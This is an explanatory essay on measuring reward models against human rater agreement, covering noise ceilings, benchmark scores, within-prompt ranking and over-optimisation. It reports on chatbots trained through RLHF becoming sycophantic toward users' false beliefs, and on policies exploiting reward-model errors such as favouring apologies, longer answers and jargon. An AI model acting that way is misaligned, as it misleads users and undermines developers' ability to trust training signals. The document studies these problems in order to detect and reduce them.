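Agreement between raters is modest in several datasets used to train or test models of preference. Zhu and colleagues cite DesignPref, in which 20 designers compared user interfaces and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. They also calculated agreement for the test set of HPSv2, in which people ranked AI-generated images. For the four best image generators, the average Kendall's tau between two people was 0.302. Kendall's tau equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so it also estimates the ICC of a single choice.

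| Dataset | Two raters agree | Range for the ceiling against one new rater |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE, graphic designs | 58% | 58–70% |
| DesignPref, user interfaces | about 63% | 63–75% |
| HPSv2 test set, images | 65% | 65–77% |
| TripScore, travel plans | 72% | 72–84% |

The figures for DesignPref assume a simple choice between two designs, and those for TripScore allow for the third option.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets of preferences between chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which gives credit when raters nearly agree on how much better one response is. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This form of kappa is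 nearly equal to an ICC, so the highest correlation a model could reach with one rater's graded preferences is about 0.52 in MultiPref and 0.62 in HelpSteer2.

Raters disagreed about which response was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement. This filtering raises both agreement and the accuracy ceiling, so a score on the filtered data overstates how well a model would do on all the pairs raters compared.

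### Reward-model benchmarks

Some reward models score far above these ranges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested a family of open reward models on seven benchmarks. Their best model has eight billion parameters and scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8% |
| RM-Bench | 96.0% |
| RMB | 89.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 87.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 86.5% |
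| JudgeBench | 83.4% |
| PPE Preference | 79.8% |

Most of the differences between these scores can't be compared with human disagreement. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their ceilings should be close to 100%. RewardBench 2 mainly asks the model to pick the best of four responses (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026), so guessing would score about 25% instead of 50%.

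PPE Preference, with 16,038 pairs that people compared, is the closest to the choices in this section and has the lowest score. If each label is one person's choice and the model had not seen the test pairs, that score implies a ceiling of at least 79.8%, apart from sampling error. The average margin is then at least 0.596, and two people would agree on at least 68% of the pairs. If the labels came from majority votes, people could agree less.

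Accuracy also varies widely by subject. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs in which people had chosen a clear winner. Leaving out ties removed some of the hardest pairs. A proprietary model was right on 87.5% of mathematics pairs, 73.9% of coding pairs and 71.5% of miscellaneous ones, while a public model scored 70.8%, 57.3% and 65.5%. Different ceilings could explain the variation between subjects, since people probably agree more about a correct calculation than about a good conversation, but they can't explain the difference between the models, which judged the same pairs.

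The ceiling changes again when a model is told whose preference to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can choose the response that suits a particular person. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. A judge with access to the relevant personal information was almost always right, so disagreement between people doesn't explain the low scores.

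### Divided pairs

A model can reach the best possible accuracy by always choosing the more popular response, without predicting whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. But the Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward model's two scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other. If the model had learned how much people agree, that probability would be close to 50% when people are divided and close to 100% for a response they all prefer.

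Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, starting from the language model Llama 3 8B. They measured the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs in MultiPref | Trained on majority votes | Trained on every rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a preference | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
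| Raters disagree | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Raters strongly prefer different responses | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The models were as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. Training on majority votes unsurprisingly has this effect, because it gives a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote the same label. Training on every rater's choice should in principle teach a model to predict the share of raters who chose each answer. It made the model less confident overall, but did not help it tell divided pairs from agreed ones. In HelpSteer2, however, the models were slightly less confident about divided pairs than about agreed ones (0.722 compared with 0.751 after training on majority votes).

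Most of the disagreement came from different preferences rather than careless rating. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of pairs on which raters disagreed and found that differences in length or detail contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed, contributed in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters disagreed on other pairs because the request was ambiguous or because one response was a refusal.

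Developers who have only one rater per pair sometimes use the strength of that rater's preference instead of a vote. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which treats "significantly better" as a probability of 0.95 and weaker preferences as 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The researchers object that developers choose these numbers by hand, and propose learning the boundaries between the categories from the data. Neither method measures a preference margin, because a strong preference isn't necessarily widely shared. In the last row of the table, some raters considered one response significantly better, while others said the same of the other response.

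Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that predicts both an average score for each response and how much people's scores will vary. Its accuracy against individual raters' choices in MultiPref was 66.4%, almost the same as the 66.3% for the ordinary model trained on majority votes. But the new model was better at separating pairs that strongly divided raters from pairs they agreed on. Its ROC AUC on this task was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the ordinary model and 0.5 for guessing.

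## What a reward model at the ceiling can still get wrong

If the company's reward model correlates 0.80 with the five-rating helpfulness means, it reaches 95% of the ceiling of 0.845, and even a perfect model could score only 0.045 higher. Developers who didn't know the ceiling might attribute the whole gap between 0.80 and 1 to their model's errors, when most of it comes from disagreement between raters.

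The company can also use the ceiling to judge whether better labels would help more than a better model. This reward model correlates about 0.95 with the signal. Against single ratings, it would score 0.55 and a rival that correlates 0.99 with the signal would score 0.57, so chance could easily reverse their order. Against means of 20 ratings, they would score 0.91 and 0.94, with much less sampling error. The company should therefore buy more ratings before it redesigns the model. The street-safety classifier reached 36% of its ceiling, so a better model would have helped far more there.

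A third cause of some shortfalls is that a reward model gives each response a single number. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen when raters value different things. A model that looked at each pair separately could match 67% of choices. A reward model's scores rank the three responses, and any ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair, so a reward model can match at most 56%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a model that distinguishes more finely between responses loses less information but encounters more of these cycles. In the paper's experiments, an intermediate level of detail often fitted people's preferences best.

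Developers mostly want a reward model as a training target, though, and a model can reach the ceiling without being a good one.

### Ranking responses to the same prompt

In training, a chatbot writes several responses to one prompt, and the reward model has to tell which are better. It never has to decide whether a recipe is more helpful than a poem that someone else asked for. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the result of idealised training:

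$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x}$$

Here π₀ is the probability that the chatbot gave response y to prompt x before training, and π is the probability afterwards. The reward model's score is r, and β is the strength of the optimisation. Z_x makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. If the reward model adds three points to the score of every response to a prompt, Z_x grows by the same factor as the numerator, so π doesn't change.

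A correlation pooled over many prompts does reward a model for knowing which prompts get high ratings. In the helpfulness data, let 0.6 of the item variance come from differences between prompts and 0.4 from differences between responses to the same prompt. The noise variance of a five-rating mean is 0.4, so

$$\text{pooled ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{1.0}{1.4}}=0.845,\qquad \text{within-prompt ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.8}}=0.71$$

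| Model's output | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Same-prompt pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole signal | 0.845 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Each prompt's average signal | 0.655 | None | 50% |
| Differences within prompts only | 0.535 | 0.71 | 100% |

The model in the second row gives every response to a prompt the same score, so it is useless for training, yet it reaches 78% of the pooled ceiling. It comes closer to that ceiling than the model in the third row, which is a perfect training target. Real reward models may well resemble the third row, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. A model that learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt therefore gets little information about the prompts' averages.

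The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the ratings and the model's scores after subtracting each prompt's average from both. The ceiling must also be calculated after subtracting prompt averages. If the same five people rate every response to a prompt, this subtraction removes the effect of their severity, and the within-prompt ceiling rises from 0.71 to 0.76.

A reward model can have a high pooled score and still be mediocre at ranking responses to the same prompt. A model that predicts every prompt's average exactly and reaches 90% of the pooled ceiling may correlate only 0.72 with the signal within prompts. With bell-shaped distributions, it would order 76% of same-prompt pairs correctly.

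### The responses change during training

As a chatbot improves, it stops writing the bad responses that were easiest to recognise. Suppose training cuts the signal variance to a tenth, while the reward model's errors and the rating noise stay the same size.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the signal | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reward model's correlation with the signal | 0.95 | 0.69 |
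| Noise ceiling, five ratings | 0.845 | 0.45 |
| Observed correlation | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Share of a high-scoring response's lead that is real | 90% | 48% |

Statisticians call this restriction of range. The reward model is as precise as before, but the remaining differences between responses are now about as small as its errors. When it scores one response well above the average, more than half of the difference is error. Human raters could check this, but restoring the ceiling to 0.845 would take 50 ratings per response.

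Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found a similar effect in automatic checkers. In one experiment, a language model solved school mathematics problems, and a response succeeded only if it was right and put its answer in a box. Training raised the success rate from 30% to 65% and the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%. The checker for boxes seemed to get much worse, as its ROC AUC for telling successes from failures dropped from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than guessing.

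The checker still recognised unboxed answers almost perfectly, but very few were left. If q is the share of failures that have a box, a flawless checker has an AUC of 1 − q/2, because it can only guess between a success and a boxed failure. In this experiment, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96.

A developer who saw the falling score might replace the checker with a worse one. In a test on short texts, Cieślak and Łubiński combined an annoyance detector with a gratitude detector. The combination was worse at recognising annoyance (an AUC of 0.57, down from 0.68) but scored higher on the overall test (0.68, up from 0.44). In an experiment with heart recordings, retraining a checker on the improved model's outputs made the checker worse at catching failures the improved model no longer made. Keeping some of those failures in the training data prevented this.

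New responses may also differ in kind from the ones in the test. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on the original responses don't guarantee good behaviour on those that training produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained only on an existing dataset ordered 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it would be used to train. Another, trained only on that language model's responses, ordered 63% of the dataset's pairs and 66% of the language model's pairs correctly. Choosing by accuracy on the dataset would have meant picking the reward model that was less accurate on the language model's responses.

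### Rare errors and over-optimisation

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose the company's model is perfect except that it scores responses containing an apology five points too high, and one response in a thousand contains an apology. Its correlation with the signal is still 0.99, so it reaches 99% of the ceiling.

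Now the company uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table assumes that the signal has a variance of 1.0 among these responses and that apologies are no better or worse than other responses.

| Responses to choose from | Chance of picking an apology | Average signal of the pick, in points above the mean | With a flawless reward model |
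|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.5 | 3.9 |

As optimisation against a reward model increases, the average score of the responses it picks keeps rising, but their quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. A correlation can miss this problem because it gives each response equal weight, while optimisation favours the highest scores, where the worst overestimates are concentrated.

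Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised against those, and tracked the gold score. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

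$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score rises at first and peaks when log d reaches a/b − 1. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons in place of a gold score.

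How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting errors. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy, since going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about a fifth. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. A noise ceiling contains neither M nor K, so it can't tell developers when to stop.

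Over-optimisation can begin early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model trained against an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test after training, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

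### The scale of the scores

Changing the scale of a reward model's scores changes the effect of training but not the model's correlation with human judgements. In the formula for idealised training, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore move a chatbot very different distances from where it started.

Scores can also be too close together. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model barely separates the responses a language model is likely to write, training improves the language model very slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks those responses. They tested this by shrinking the differences between a gold model's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy but improved the language model much more slowly than reward models that correctly ordered only 59% to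 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses.

More surprisingly, for the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself, whose scores are by definition a perfect copy of the signal. The imperfect model's scores were more spread out, so they gave a stronger push. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy mattered more the longer training went on.

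### Learning people's mistakes

A reward model at the ceiling has learned any bias that all raters share, and optimising a chatbot against the model can make that bias much stronger in the chatbot than it was in the raters. Shapira and colleagues study this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Most of their analysis assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that fits people's choices as well as possible, so it applies to models at the ceiling.

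Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees in 20% of its responses and corrects the user in the rest. Raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly scores agreement about 0.5 points higher than correction. If all agreeing responses get the same score, and so do all correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β).

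| Strength of optimisation, β | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 10 | 97% |

Optimisation turns a mild preference among raters into almost uniform behaviour. It increases any behaviour for which the responses showing it have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the others. If a chatbot never agreed with the false belief before optimisation, the process would have no agreement to amplify.

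Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

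These prompts all contained a planted mistake or challenge, so the figure doesn't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The experiment also can't separate the raters' bias from errors in fitting their choices, because public reward models are not at the ceiling. However, Shapira and colleagues cite independent evidence of the bias from earlier work, in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness.

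As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 points would keep agreement at 20%. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, which the model might learn to evade during training. They have not tested their version in full training. *CriticHack* (2026) applies the same formula to visual reward models for robots and predicts before training which behaviours will become more common.

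### Do better scores produce better chatbots?

Benchmark scores predict results well when a reward model chooses among finished responses, and less well when it is used to train a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. In the first test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

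Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor results. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, provided they came from the same base model as the one in training and had learned from similar kinds of prompts. Results dropped sharply when either condition was not met, even for some reward models with top benchmark scores. They call a good score necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

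Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the source of the human preference pairs on which the best Skywork model scored 79.8%, is unusual because its creators checked it against people's opinions of chatbots trained using the reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They built a training set from each model's highest-scoring responses and some of its lower-ranked ones, then used each set to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Visitors to the comparison site Chatbot Arena voted between the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

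Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted these votes best, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because training exploits weaknesses. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. How well each reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots overall had almost no relation to the votes. As with pooled and within-prompt correlations, a model can get the broad averages right and still be poor at choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

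The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results also inflates it. The chatbots differed little, and four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error. The training used only responses that the original model had written, so the chatbots had less opportunity to find the reward models' errors than they would have had with PPO.

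Other studies report that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse language model. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models that were between 44% and 77% accurate, depending on the task and the length of training. Moderately accurate reward models gave the best results. But Chen and colleagues scored the results with three further reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best ones used in training. Some of the paradox could therefore come from errors in those three models.

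*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares AI judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the language model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the same evaluator. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy was also a better trainer than a later version from the same training run with 82.3%.

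The gold evaluator may have favoured the immediate judges, because it also answers without reasoning and comes from the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the immediate judges' side in 42 of them, or about half. In one run, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training opened with the same line. The study is strong evidence that accuracy on fixed responses can fail to predict success against the same evaluator in training, but weak evidence about which judge produces better stories.

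### What to report alongside the ceiling

Any score on a fixed set of responses has these problems, whether it is a raw correlation, an accuracy or a comparison with a typical rater. Correcting for rating noise still makes such a score easier to interpret. How much more a developer needs to know depends on how strongly responses will be optimised against the reward model. A within-prompt correlation close to its ceiling is good evidence that the model will work for choosing among 16 responses. For long reinforcement learning, the developer also has to look for errors that optimisation would exploit.

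A random sample is a poor way to find them. In the example with apologies, a random sample of 200 responses has only an 18% chance of including an apology. If the company instead generates 100,000 responses and has people rate the 200 with the highest scores, nearly half of those will be apologies, and the ratings would expose the error immediately without costing any more to collect.

To detect biases that the raters share, the company needs prompts with known answers. It can plant a false belief in each prompt, as Shapira and colleagues did, and report how often the reward model scores a response that agrees with the belief above one that corrects it. It should also publish the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, using responses from the language model it intends to train.

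During training, people should rate fresh responses at several stages, and the test set should keep some of the early failures so that a narrower range of quality isn't mistaken for a worse reward model. The developers can also use the fresh ratings to retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. People should also compare the trained chatbot with the original without knowing which is which. If the reward model's scores have risen but people don't prefer the new chatbot, the developers should go back to an earlier version, even if the reward model came close to its ceiling.
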